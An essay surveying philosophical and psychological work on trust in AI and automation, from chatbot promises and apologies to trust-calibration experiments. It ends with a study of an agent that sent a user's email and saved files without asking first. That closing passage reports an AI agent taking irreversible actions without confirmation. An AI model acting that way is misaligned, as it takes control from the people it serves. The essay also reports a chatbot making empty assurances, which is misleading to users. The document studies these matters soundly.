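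Better models may eliminate such errors, but this wouldn't settle whether a model can have a commitment in Hawley's sense. A person who promises something she can't do has still committed herself, and others can hold her to it. Hawley's account ignores motives, so it looks like the easiest for a language model to satisfy, but under that account a model's promise would still bind no one. The user might say that the promise binds the company because the chatbot speaks on its behalf. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that this won't work, and that responsibility for what a chatbot says seems to belong to the chatbot itself. We would then have to either deny that chatbots really speak or broaden our idea of responsibility to include them.

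Apologies raise the same difficulty more sharply. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) describes an exchange from October 2024 in which a user began a conversation by telling Microsoft's Copilot that a wrong answer a few days earlier had cost $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry, asked what the topic had been, and added that the user's trust was important to it. Magnus and colleagues compare such replies with the philosopher Nick Smith's description of a full apology, in which someone accepts responsibility for a wrong, feels sorrow or guilt, and promises not to repeat it. They argue that chatbots lack the moral agency to apologise, and that a chatbot can copy the word "I" from human writing without having any beliefs about itself.

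The promise not to repeat the wrong is the easiest part to check. A chatbot with no memory between conversations cannot apply a lesson from one user's complaint to the next conversation, so any assurance that it will do better next time is empty. Developers can give it a memory, but that won't give it remorse. On Holton's account, users trust a chatbot if they treat it as responsible and are ready to feel betrayed. Some users may well do so, and their attitude would then fully count as trust, but a critic could still doubt that it is appropriate to trust a chatbot in this way.

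Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, add that the answer may depend on what developers are trying to build. They hold that trusting someone is a way of treating them as a person. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude describes Claude in terms that fit this attitude. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's proposed "Scientist AI", by contrast, is meant to be safe because it has no agency. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues argue that such a system could be neither honest nor dishonest, so its designers should speak of its reliability instead. They take no position on whether any AI system could be a person. On their view, the second premise holds by design for Bengio's system but remains unsettled for Claude.

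Goodwill is the hardest factor to find in a language model, because a system that cares and one that doesn't could produce the same kind words. In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) argues that cooperative speakers respect their listeners, which means giving proper weight to what the listeners want from the conversation and acting accordingly. We owe such speakers the same respect in return. Almotahari argues that we don't owe it to present language models, and that they therefore cannot respect us.

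This argument will persuade only people who already agree with Almotahari about what we owe to models. If respect is a disposition to weigh a listener's purposes and act on them, a model trained to work out what a user needs might seem to have it. Almotahari rules this out on the grounds that the model has no moral standing, but someone unsure about its standing has no reason to accept that step.

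Another argument concerns what models understand. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts* (2026) argues that language models cannot grasp causes, and therefore cannot understand other minds or perform acts such as promising. This argument would fail if a model did grasp causes. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) think we should take seriously the idea that chatbots can make assertions, though they find the objections weighty. Even if chatbots can make assertions, it doesn't follow that they wish anyone well.

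Hardin's account sets a different requirement, that the trustee look after the trustor's interests in order to preserve their relationship. According to Hatherley, Hardin refused to extend the account to machines and would not trust "a fully programmed automaton" even if it tried to serve his interests. A chatbot's maker has a reason to want customers to come back, but that is a reason to trust the company rather than the chatbot. Only risk-assessment views imply that a machine can in principle meet every condition for trust, since on these views trust depends just on how likely the model is to fail.

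### Whether the mistake matters

Mainz's reply is what he calls the "so what" objection. Even if medical AI can be reliable but never trustworthy, he argues, patients and doctors care mostly about whether it is accurate and consistent. He compares complaining that it can't be trusted to complaining that a vintage sports car doesn't love its owner. He makes an exception for a highly developed conscious AI.

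This reply works well for a narrow task with a clear measure of success, such as detecting a tumour on a scan, but less well when people cannot specify in advance everything they want, as with Baier and her plumber. Suppose a cancer patient is a violinist who would accept a shorter life to avoid a drug that numbs her fingers. A doctor who cares about her has a reason to find this out. A program will collect this information only if its design or training leads it to, and she can't tell from a record of average survival whether it will.

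Ryan thinks that talk of trustworthy AI is mistaken and also undermines the value of trust between people. He recommends the phrase "reliable AI" instead. Durán and Pozzi report that the medical ethicists DeCamp and Tilburt have a related fear, that promoting trust in AI could erode the deeper, moral trust that patients place in doctors. Alglave (2026), in *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done to love*, compares the spread of the word "trust" to advertisements that ask people whether they "love" their oven. But she still uses the word, and proposes ten grounds on which a user such as her grandmother might trust an AI system, including accountability and a practical way to have errors corrected.

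The claim that talk of trusting machines devalues trust is a prediction about people, and these writers offer no measurements to support it. People have long said they trust their cars to start, and this does not seem to have made them expect less of their friends.

Ryan's other worry, that calling AI trustworthy moves blame away from its makers, is more concrete. If a self-driving car crashes because of a software fault, he thinks it would be absurd for the manufacturer to escape responsibility by pointing to the car's autonomy. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson likewise expects some companies to blame their systems' characteristics to avoid liability, according to Durán and Pozzi. But trust and blame are separate questions, and trusting one party doesn't normally excuse another. A hospital can trust a surgeon completely and still have to pay for her mistakes. The danger Ryan describes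 arises when a company presents its program as the responsible party, because a program has no money to pay compensation and can't feel blame.

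## Accounts of trust that include machines

Several philosophers accept that today's machines have no goodwill and cannot take blame, but still think it makes sense to trust them. Some define trust by what the person trusting does or thinks, while others start from what the machine is for.

### Trust as no longer checking

In 2020 Ferrario, Loi and Viganò described a minimal form of trust called simple trust. A person trusts something in this sense if she is willing to rely on it for some goal and plans to do so "without intentionally generating and/or processing further information" about its ability to achieve that goal (quoted in Viehoff 2023, *Making Trust Safe for AI?*). A doctor with a new diagnostic program might at first compare its results with her own and revise her opinion of it after each case. At this stage she relies on the program but doesn't yet trust it. She starts to trust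 it when she stops revising her opinion and just uses it. Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, call this approach "trust as anti-monitoring".

The account explains why secretly following a driver home seems incompatible with trusting him. But Viehoff points out that it also implies Kant's neighbours, the standard example of mere reliance, trusted him once they stopped checking whether he was on time. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* also objects that a doctor's disposition not to check is an attitude to her own conduct and implies nothing about what the program or its makers ought to do, so she can blame only herself if the program fails.

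The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, looks instead at the trustor's state of mind. On his account, people who trust something accept without thinking that it will do its job, and tend to push aside questions about whether it will. A beginner halfway up a climbing wall relies on her rope for her life but doesn't yet trust it, because she keeps worrying about it even though she has read that modern ropes don't break in normal use. In the training Nguyen describes, climbers repeatedly climb slightly above the last anchor point and jump off, until falling becomes boring. Experienced climbers give the rope no thought and can concentrate on the climb.

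Nguyen's account distinguishes trust from reliance without mentioning motives, and it explains a case that is hard to explain in terms of goodwill. After another driver hit him head-on, Nguyen thought no worse of the average driver's goodwill and relied on other drivers as much as before, but he couldn't stop being suspicious of them. He also suggests how objects can betray us. By trusting things, we make them part of how we think and act, as our hands and memory are. When one of them fails, we feel an alienation that he considers close to betrayal. A driver whose steering suddenly fails will therefore react more sharply than someone whose bookshelf collapses.

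Other philosophers agree that people can trust objects. Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, describes a basic trust that comes before any justified belief and that people place in objects and their own senses as well as in one another. Tallant, in *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn’t*, accepts that people trust ladders but thinks this is a mistake because, as Viehoff explains his view, it credits the ladder with the features of an agent. Nguyen's climber doesn't seem to make that mistake, since she can trust her rope while knowing it is only a rope.

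Nguyen's account of trust as an unquestioning attitude is harder to apply to a decision that someone makes only once, because they can't build up trust through practice. A cancer patient who is still weighing a program's record doesn't yet trust it in Nguyen's sense, and she would probably be unwise to stop asking questions. Nguyen also warns against "technological gullibility", the habit of building new devices into one's life without considering how they might change one's attention and values. He presents the unquestioning attitude as one form of trust alongside trust in agents, so his account doesn't show that a program can be trusted as a doctor can.

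### Putting reliance first

Ferrario has since given trust a smaller role. In *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he argues that reliance is the relationship that matters and that trust is a property that reliance has in varying degrees. He starts from what people expect when they rely on an AI system. They want it to serve their goal without wasting their time and effort, and they want their reliance to be based on what it can really do.

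Ferrario's example is Bob, a lung specialist who uses a program to look for COVID-19 on X-rays. Bob's reliance is appropriate, because he follows the program when it is right and his own judgement when it is wrong. His colleagues do equally well, but Bob also studies the program's documentation, interrupts them for second opinions and gets an engineer to build him a special interface. In Ferrario's view, the colleagues trust the program more than Bob does, because they achieve the same results with less checking.

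Ferrario's model draws on work by the philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo and by Loi and colleagues. In the model, a person's trust in a system falls as they monitor it more and rises with the net gain they expect from relying on it. That expected gain depends on how confident they are in the system, so Bob can come to trust the program more as his confidence grows, even if his hospital requires a fixed set of checks.

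This approach lets researchers study how much people check, and whether they follow a system at the right times, without first agreeing on what trust is. Ferrario acknowledges that the model still needs systematic testing. A drawback is that anyone who relies on something counts as trusting it to some degree, including the owner of an alarm clock. A patient might also distrust her hospital's program but have no other hospital within reach. She cannot check the program's choices, and she still expects to live longer with the treatment than without any. The model seems to assign her a high level of trust, even though she fails to check only because she is helpless.

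### Standards that come from a machine's function

Simion and Kelp's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2023) starts with the machine, whereas the accounts so far mostly describe the person who trusts. They hold that being trustworthy means being disposed to meet one's obligations, and that an artefact's obligations come from its functions. These can be design functions, which depend on what the designers intended, or etiological functions, which depend on a history of success. Hearts, for example, exist today partly because they pumped blood in our ancestors, so a heart that doesn't pump blood properly is malfunctioning. A knife has both kinds of function, since its designer meant it to cut and knives have survived because they cut. If the two conflict, Simion and Kelp give priority to the etiological function.

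Simion and Kelp apply their account to a cancer-detecting program that works exactly as its designers planned but cannot recognise the most ordinary tumours. One way of extending Hawley's account to machines is to say that a machine's only commitments are those in its design. This program would then be as trustworthy as one that finds ordinary tumours. On Simion and Kelp's account, it is less trustworthy. Hospitals keep using such programs because they find tumours, so one that misses ordinary tumours fails to meet its obligations even though it follows its design.

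A critic could reply that a function is not an obligation. A blunt knife doesn't do what knives are for, but it hasn't wronged anyone, and Ryan would say that Simion and Kelp have merely described a good tool. The account also has trouble with new kinds of machine, which have no history. The first program to choose whole courses of cancer treatment might have only the function its designers gave it, which would leave nothing to correct a bad design.

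In *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Philip Nickel also bases expectations on a program's function, but he assigns the obligations to people. On his account, clinicians trust a program when they give it discretionary authority, letting it answer questions that no rule settles in advance. They must also expect it to answer well and think that it should. For example, a clinician who used to judge from experience whether a frail patient should have a treatment may now rely largely on a colour-coded risk score. The program is then "the object, but not the bearer, of a moral obligation". Its makers must ensure that it does the job properly, and they owe this to the clinician who gave it part of her authority.

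Nickel can therefore explain how a company wrongs clinicians if it invites them to depend on a program that isn't fit for the task. Simple trust leaves this out. But if the obligations belong to the makers, the clinician may trust only them, a possibility Nickel leaves open. He observes that good engineers can produce a bad program, so someone can think well of the engineers without thinking well of the program. He also suggests that clinicians may trust the makers through the program without knowing who they are, as someone in quarantine can trust whoever delivers the parcels. Ryan could accept much of this, since he already thinks we can trust the people behind AI.

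### Machines that seem like someone

Mark Coeckelbergh's 2012 article *Can we trust robots?* begins with how machines appear to us. It contrasts two approaches to trust. In the "contractarian-individualist" approach, separate individuals decide whether to trust each other. In the "phenomenological-social" approach, trust is already part of people's relationships, and they seldom decide whether to trust. If a robot looks and behaves enough like a social partner, people may relate to it as almost another person and have what Coeckelbergh calls quasi-trust or virtual trust in it.

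The account of virtual trust seems to describe well how someone might come to trust a chatbot. A patient who can't sleep and gets unhurried, friendly answers from one may trust it before asking herself whether she should. But Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, note that virtual trust is based on a robot's appearance of trustworthiness. Con artists appear trustworthy too, so the account helps explain why people trust a machine but doesn't give them a reason to trust it.

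### One concept of trust or two

Zanotti and colleagues propose using two concepts, one for trust in people and one for trust in AI. They were responding partly to the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the European Commission's expert group, who called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense". In their view, both kinds of trust require something ethical as well as reliability, and both give people some assurance when they are vulnerable. The ethical part may be goodwill or a sense of obligation in a person, while in an AI system it consists of features such as fairness, transparency and respect for users' autonomy.

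Zanotti and colleagues illustrate the shared core with someone who climbs a rickety ladder while a colleague, Jessie, holds it. The climber can't be certain that Jessie won't let go, but Jessie has a moral obligation not to do so on purpose, which gives the climber some assurance beyond Jessie's record of holding ladders. They think that values and ethical constraints built into an AI system can give its users similar assurance. They don't want a further concept for lifts or thermostats, because AI systems act with more autonomy, are often opaque and increasingly make or shape decisions that greatly affect people's lives.

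The comparison with Jessie is the weakest part of the proposal. Jessie can recognise the obligation and be blamed for ignoring it, whereas a constraint in a program is a component that may or may not work. It provides assurance only if it is reliable or somebody has a duty to maintain it. One of the proposal's examples also concerns reliability more than ethics. Some programs for detecting skin cancer are significantly less accurate on dark skin, which is unfair but is also a failure of reliability for those patients. Transparency and human oversight support the proposal better, because a program could be accurate for everyone and still lack both.

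Viehoff chooses between concepts of trust by asking what such a concept should do for us. He suggests that it should distinguish trust from reliance, help to explain behaviour, fit people's emotional reactions and make sense of distrust. Most philosophers have neglected distrust when discussing machines. If trust applies only to agents, then nobody can trust or distrust a program that isn't an agent, and a patient who says "I don't trust this program" is as confused as one who says she does. Viehoff argues that narrow accounts of trust therefore limit people's ability to distrust machines.

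A defender of a narrow account could suggest that she call the program unreliable or say she distrusts its makers. Often that would be enough, but she may think the program is very accurate and still object to what it aims at, without knowing who made it or whether they meant harm.

### What the makers and doctors owe the patient

Suppose the woman with colon cancer asks why the program chose one drug over another. The accounts of Nickel, Simion and Kelp, and Zanotti and colleagues all allow her to call the program trustworthy, but they differ on whether anyone must answer her.

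Simion and Kelp think a program needs to explain its decisions only if its function requires it to. A credit-scoring program probably has this obligation, in their view, because a rejected applicant needs to know how to improve her score. A diagnostic program need not explain much to patients, because lay people could understand little of a complicated diagnosis. If choosing a treatment is like making a diagnosis, nobody fails a patient by leaving her question about it unanswered. But a patient, like the credit applicant, can sometimes act on an explanation. For example, a violinist who learns that the program ignored the risk of numb fingers can ask for a different drug.

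On Nickel's account, the program's makers owe the patient's clinicians the special obligation that comes with discretionary authority, though they must also take due care towards her. Her clinicians need good reasons for letting the program answer this question, and she depends on them to have checked. A record of making fewer mistakes than they do can be such a reason, even if they don't know how the program works. One could extend Nickel's reasoning to say that the patient also hands over authority when she consents, since the program is settling which risks she will take with her own body. The makers would then owe the special obligation to her directly.

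Zanotti and colleagues would give the patient the most information. They draw on the European guidelines, which call for developers to be open about what a system can do and what it is for, and to make its decisions explainable, as far as possible, to the people they affect. The guidelines also require human oversight. On this view, a program with an excellent record would be less trustworthy if the hospital refused to tell the patient what the program was for.

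### A program that works exactly as designed

Now imagine another hospital, whose program is designed to reduce costs. When an expensive treatment would give a patient only a few more months of life, the program picks a cheaper one. It follows this rule without error. The hospital tells patients only that the program "selects the right treatment", and they assume the program is meant to keep them alive as long as possible.

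Under simple trust and the accounts of Nguyen and Coeckelbergh, a patient can trust this program as fully as a good one if she simply stops checking it, stops questioning it or responds to its friendly manner. The accounts describe her attitude correctly, since people do trust what harms them, but judging her trust misplaced requires a separate standard. Ferrario's later account partly supplies one, because it counts reliance as appropriate only if it serves the goal of the person relying. The hospital manager's reliance on the program meets this standard and the patient's doesn't, so the program's performance can't settle whose goal should count.

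Simion and Kelp seem to have a better answer to the case of a program that cuts patients' lives short to save money. On their account, a program's obligations come from its etiological function, which is the success that explains why programs of its kind continue to exist. If hospitals use treatment-choosing programs because they help patients, this one fails to meet its obligations. But perhaps such programs spread because they save hospitals money, in which case this one meets them. Simion and Kelp allow the speaker's interests to affect which obligations are relevant, so patients and managers can hold the same program to different ones. This doesn't help the patient if prolonging her life was never among the program's obligations.

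Nickel discusses a similar danger, that managers might secretly use a clinical decision-support program to compare their clinicians' performance. He considers a clinician's trust unsound if she doesn't know about such a use and wouldn't endorse it. By the same reasoning, doctors' trust in the cost-saving program is unsound if the hospital has hidden its purpose from them. If the doctors know and approve, the case is less clear, because Nickel counts lower costs among the practical reasons for giving a program authority. He can still object that the program must not undermine patients' well-being. But his test of soundness depends on what the clinician would endorse, even though the patient is the one who loses months of life.

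For Zanotti and colleagues, the concealment and the harm each count against the program. Their account has more trouble with a rule that the hospital announces and applies equally to everyone. Public health services also refuse some expensive treatments so that they can afford to treat other people, and many citizens consider this fair. The account's list includes both fairness and the prevention of harm, without ranking them. Still, an open rule would let the patient object or look for another hospital.

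### Which disagreements matter in practice

Part of the dispute is about words. Ryan and Nickel could agree that a hospital's program has no feelings, that the doctors have stopped checking it and that its makers are to blame if it is defective, and still disagree about whether the doctors trust it. Mainz notes in his reply to Hatherley that at least one philosophical account of trust implies that medical AI can be trustworthy, so the same program can count as trustworthy on one account and not on another. Viehoff thinks it wouldn't matter which concept people used if they all shared it and knew what they meant by it.

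People don't all mean the same thing by "trustworthy," and the difference can cause harm. A hospital might call its program trustworthy because it is accurate, while patients think the word means the program is intended to serve their interests. Replacing "trustworthy" with "reliable" would prevent that misunderstanding, but it could also narrow what inspectors look for. An inspector who asked only about reliability would have to approve a cost-saving program that did its task reliably, even if it didn't serve patients' interests.

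The disagreement about obligations would remain even if everyone agreed on whether to say "trust" or "reliance". Simion and Kelp would let a diagnostic program leave most of its working unexplained to patients, whereas Zanotti and colleagues want explanations to reach the people affected wherever possible. A hospital would still have to choose between these policies and decide whether to tell patients a program's purpose before they consent. At the cost-saving hospital, a patient who knew the purpose could seek a treatment that gives her several more months.

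## How trust in automation forms, changes and is measured

Patients at the cost-saving hospital misplaced their trust because of one vague sentence about its program. Since the 1980s, engineers and psychologists have studied how such information leads people to trust a machine, and how that trust leads them to use it. By "trust" they mean an attitude towards the machine, and their findings hold whether or not philosophers would call that attitude trust.

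### From information to reliance and back

Lee and See treat the sequence from beliefs to behaviour as part of a loop. For example, a nurse whose ward has bought a pump that adjusts patients' painkillers automatically starts with information from the manual, her colleagues and the pump's display. From this she forms beliefs, such as that the pump keeps doses within safe limits, and these beliefs give rise to trust. Her trust, her workload, the risk she sees, the effort of setting up the pump and her confidence in her own skill together determine whether she intends to use it. She may still fail to act on that intention if she is short of time or sets the pump up wrongly. If she does use it, she sees how it performs, and that information starts the loop again.

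The people around her also affect the loop. She hears gossip about the pump and learns its reputation before she touches it, and the habits of her profession influence how she interprets what she sees. Lee and See cite a study in which pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did.

Trust leads people to use a machine, and using it can build more trust, so a small difference between two people can grow into a large one. If one nurse is slightly more willing to try a pump that sets doses automatically, she switches it on, watches it work and comes to trust it more. Her colleague keeps setting doses by hand and learns nothing that might change her mind. Lee and See think this helps explain why operators tend to settle on fully automatic or fully manual control. They add that people may check a machine less once they trust it, so their trust can keep growing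 even if the machine occasionally fails.

How trust in a machine forms and changes depends a lot on whether people can watch the machine work without relying on it. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, give two examples. Air traffic controllers can see how well a radar is working even when they don't accept its information, but the only way to find out how well a photocopier sorts pages is to let it sort some.

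### Three grounds for trust and three ways of taking them in

People can base their trust in a machine on information about its performance, process or purpose. Performance is what the machine does, including its past record. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers made it and whether people are using it as they intended. For the woman with colon cancer, survival figures are evidence of the program's performance. An explanation of how it weighs side effects against survival is information about its process, and a statement that its makers built it to prolong life is information about its purpose.

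People use what they know about one of these to guess at the others. The patients at the cost-saving hospital heard that the program "selects the right treatment", which describes its performance, and wrongly inferred its purpose. Lee and See also report that trust is more fragile when it has only one basis. Someone who knows only that a machine has always worked loses her whole reason for trusting it the first time it fails. If she also understands how it works, she may be able to tell whether the failure is likely to happen again.

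Lee and See distinguish three routes by which people take in such information. The analytic route is to reason from evidence about how likely a failure is and how bad it would be. The analogical route is to judge by category, rule or reputation, as when people trust an engineer they have never met because engineers are trained and regulated. Gossip also works this way. In one experiment, false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but a rumour that understated how common false alarms were counteracted the effect.

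Lee and See think the affective route, in which trust comes from feelings, has the most influence, because feelings affect reasoning more than the reverse. They cite gambling experiments in which healthy people showed a bodily stress response and began to avoid risky choices before they could identify them as risky. Patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex showed no such response and played much worse. These experiments support a claim about trust in machines only indirectly, since they tested gambling. Lee and See also quote a boiler operator who used to judge how the boiler was running by its sound and the colour of the fire, and who felt uncomfortable when a computer system cut him off from both. His discomfort was arguably reasonable, since he had lost evidence he knew how to interpret.

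### Calibration, misuse and disuse

Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the machine's capability, and undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust that falls short of it. They also describe resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. A doctor has poor resolution if she rates her trust at 70 for a program that is right 95% of the time and at 65 for one that is right 60% of the time.

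Specificity is how closely trust follows particular functions of a machine, or changes in the machine over time. Suppose a program is excellent on common cancers and poor on rare ones. A doctor with moderate trust in the whole program might look well calibrated on average, but she would trust it too little for most of her patients and too much for the few with rare cancers. If her trust also changed slowly, she would keep following the program for some time after a faulty update.

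Poorly calibrated trust can lead to two kinds of mistake, which Parasuraman and Riley distinguished in 1997. Misuse is relying on automation when one shouldn't, as when a ship's crew failed to notice that their navigation system had malfunctioned. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See give the example of paper mill operators who refused to use automatic controllers.

Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman found in 1993 that people with a strong general tendency to trust automation detected 53.4% of its failures in one condition, compared with 18.7% for less trusting people. This is surprising because trusting people might seem more likely to misuse machines. Lee and See suggest that they may be better at adjusting their trust to the circumstances, though they say this needs more research.

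The level of reliability at which trust in a machine starts to fall steeply depends on the system and the situation. Researchers have variously put it at 90%, 70% and 60%.

### Experiments in a simulated factory

Much of the evidence on how trust changes comes from a computer simulation of a pasteurisation plant, which heats milk or juice to make it safe. In the version that Gao and Lee describe, participants tried to produce as much juice as possible without burning it or having to run it through the system again. They could control the pumps and heater by hand, leave them to automatic controllers, or switch between the two. Researchers introduced faults and recorded participants' trust ratings and whether they used manual or automatic control.

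In experiments published in 1996, Muir and Moray found that operators used automation they trusted and did the work by hand when they distrusted it. The more they trusted the automation, the less they monitored it. According to Lee and See, a small fault with unpredictable effects reduced trust more than a large but constant one. This makes sense because an operator can compensate for a constant fault, such as a pump that always delivers a tenth too little.

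In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), John Lee reported four experiments with a similar plant. He and Neville Moray published papers on this work in 1992 and 1994. They found that trust fell most right after a fault, but the effect lasted for several trials. Once the fault had gone, trust recovered slowly and incompletely. When a fault persisted, trust fell until operators understood it and learned to work around it. Trust was fairly specific to each controller, and a fault in one didn't reduce trust in similar controllers that worked independently.

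Lee and Moray also found that operators tended to take over when their confidence in their own skill exceeded their trust in the automation, and to leave it running when the reverse was true. Other studies also suggest that self-confidence matters. Errors by a car navigation system reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a city they knew than in one they didn't. In another experiment, people had more confidence in themselves than in an automatic system that copied their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did.

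Lee and Moray expressed the change in trust as an equation, which *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) gives in this form:

Trust(t) = φ₁ Trust(t−1) + A₁ Performance(t) + A₁φ₂ Performance(t−1) + A₂ Fault(t) + A₂φ₃ Fault(t−1) + a(t)

t is the current trial and t−1 is the one before. Performance is the plant's output, Fault records pump faults, and a(t) is random variation. The other symbols are weights that the researchers estimate from participants' ratings. Trust therefore depends on the plant's current and previous performance and on how much the operator already trusted it. The weight φ₁ represents inertia, since a larger value means more of the old trust carries over.

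A simpler rule with invented numbers illustrates the pattern:

New trust = old trust + 0.3 × (observed performance − old trust)

Suppose an operator's trust in a pump is 80 out of 100 and the pump's performance drops to 20 for one period. Her trust falls by 30% of the 60-point gap, or 18 points, to 62. If performance then returns to 80 and stays there, her trust rises to 67.4, 71.2 and 73.8 over the next three periods, still 6.2 points below where it started.

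*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reports that failures change people's trust much more than successes do, whereas the rule treats the two alike. If the operator's trust closed only 15% of the gap after each good period, it would recover to just 68.9 after three. The paper also reports that an average person's trust stabilizes over repeated use of the same automation.

High self-confidence can stop trust from recovering. Suppose two operators' trust is at 62 after the fault, and each takes over whenever her self-confidence is higher than her trust. An operator with self-confidence of 50 leaves the pump on automatic, sees it work and recovers her trust as above. One with self-confidence of 70 switches to manual control. If she can't see how well the automatic controller would have done, her trust stays at 62 even though the pump now works perfectly. If she could see this, her trust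 would pass 70 after two good periods and she would switch back. Lee and See suggest that the difficulty of judging automation while it is switched off may be one reason trust fails to recover fully.

Lee and Moray used a second equation to predict reliance, meaning how much participants used the automatic controls. In Gao and Lee's description, its inputs were the difference between trust and self-confidence, the operator's previous use of the controls, and the operator's individual bias for or against automation. According to Lee's thesis, the equation explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in reliance (Lee and See give 60% to 86%). These figures are high for a study of behaviour, but trust doesn't account for all of the explained variance, because the equation also includes previous use, and someone who used the automatic pump in the last trial will probably use it in the next.

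In Gao and Lee's model, people switch between automatic and manual control only when the difference between their trust in the automation and their self-confidence passes a threshold. Gao and Lee compared the model with data from 24 people, some of whom heard a continuous sound that varied with the state of the plant they were operating, while others heard unrelated noise. Those who heard the informative sound had better calibrated trust. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in reliance, though Gao and Lee chose some of its settings to fit the same data.

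Later work has confirmed only some of these findings. For a 2020 thesis, *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, Jieun Lee repeated Muir and Moray's experimental tasks with 12 male students and a reprogrammed milk plant. In the original, trust depended first on faith in the machine, then on its dependability and finally on its predictability. In Lee's study, dependability was generally the best predictor of trust throughout. *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists the 2021 published version as a failed replication. But the thesis did find that trust grew with use and that error-free experience could restore it after a fault. Some driving studies have found that trust recovers completely.

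The finding that people lose trust and then regain it therefore looks sounder than any account of the order in which they come to rely on different grounds for trust. It is less certain how far this finding applies to high-stakes decisions, because mistakes in a simulated juice plant harm nobody, and a cancer patient has no series of trials in which to rebuild her trust.

### Why different measures of trust disagree

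Trust is an attitude, so researchers can't observe it directly and have to infer it. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021) divides their methods into self-report, behaviour and physiology. For self-report, people fill in questionnaires, rating how far they agree with statements about a system. For behaviour, researchers record whether people use the system, follow its advice or check its work. Physiological measures include eye tracking, which *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) mentions as a way to infer trust from moment to moment.

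Some researchers have adapted the Trust Game so that participants send money to an AI system, which decides how much to return. The amount people send is meant to indicate how much they trust the system. Everett and colleagues point out that AI systems are unlikely to value money as people do. A participant who sends a large sum may therefore be guessing how somebody programmed the system, rather than judging whether another person will resist the temptation to keep the money.

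These measures often disagree because they record different stages of Lee and See's loop. A surgeon who trusts a program but trusts her own judgment more will rate it highly and seldom use it. A questionnaire at the end of a session can also miss a fall in trust halfway through. Many researchers write their own questions without first checking what the questions measure, so two studies of "trust" may have measured different things.

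Even an accurate measure of trust or use wouldn't show whether people rely on a machine at the right times. They can over-rely on it by accepting wrong advice, or under-rely on it by rejecting correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that tried to measure this directly. In most of them, participants answered, saw the AI's advice and then answered again, so the researchers could see which advice had changed their minds.

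Suppose a program reads 100 scans and gets 90 right. A doctor who accepts every result will also get 90 right, and both her trust rating and the log of use may show no problem. But she has accepted all ten errors, and nothing in her behaviour shows that she can recognise one. Raees and Papangelis would not count her reliance as appropriate, because she is merely complying. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, so their results may not apply to doctors.

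### Performance trust and moral trust

Questionnaires also disagree because "I trust this system" can mean at least two things. Everett and colleagues describe a model that separates performance trust, the expectation that a system will be reliable and capable, from moral trust, the expectation that it will be ethical and sincere. People can place moral trust in a system that has no morals if they judge it as if it did. One widely used questionnaire combines the two kinds of trust by asking whether a system is reliable and whether it has integrity.

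A patient who knew what the cost-saving hospital's program was for could reasonably have high performance trust in it and low moral trust, because it follows its rule without error and the rule works against her. A single trust score would hide this difference. Trust in autonomous weapons is similarly split, since they might be more efficient than human soldiers, but people strongly distrust them, largely because they consider the weapons less moral.

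Everett and colleagues cite a study of 20 AI systems in which judgements of a system's performance and morality were both associated with overall trust. Performance was the stronger indicator for some systems, such as Google Maps, and morality was stronger for others, such as autonomous killer drones. People understandably care more about the intentions of a weapon than those of a map, and they may also care about the intentions of a program that decides who gets an expensive drug.

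*Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a meta-analysis, combined data from 65 articles to find out what predicts trust. It grouped possible predictors into features of the person, features of the AI and the context they share, and found that all three groups predicted trust. Significant predictors included the AI's reliability and its resemblance to a human being. Some predictors were unrelated to how well the AI performed.

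The article presents its results as a way for designers to raise or lower trust "as they require". A company could therefore make people trust a program more by giving it a human voice or face, without making it any better. That would improve calibration for people who trusted the program too little and worsen it for those who already trusted it enough. The tactic may work especially well for chatbots. Everett and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which performance predicted trust in every type of AI examined, but mattered relatively less for chatbots and social robots than for automated vehicles and plain algorithms.

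### When a machine acts instead of advising

Most research on trust in AI concerns systems that give advice, which people can reject. But AI agents can send messages, change files and run commands themselves. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) asked 20 computer science students to complete five tasks with an agent called OpenClaw. After each task, the students rated its success, their trust in the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting, on a scale from 1 to 5.

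| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend one of three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which assignment file to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The researchers considered the assignment check the highest-stakes task, because a mistake could mean handing in the wrong file. But students trusted the agent with it about as much as with the easy tasks. They could look at the file before submitting it, but they could not take back the email the agent sent to someone else. All 20 said the riskiest part of the email task was that the agent had sent the message without asking for confirmation.

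Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret". Most of the students thought the email was adequate or good, but they objected that the agent had sent it without their approval. One admitted telling the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought the agent should have stopped for a person to review it. Eight students were also surprised that the agent had saved a schedule to their folder, although the schedule was useful.

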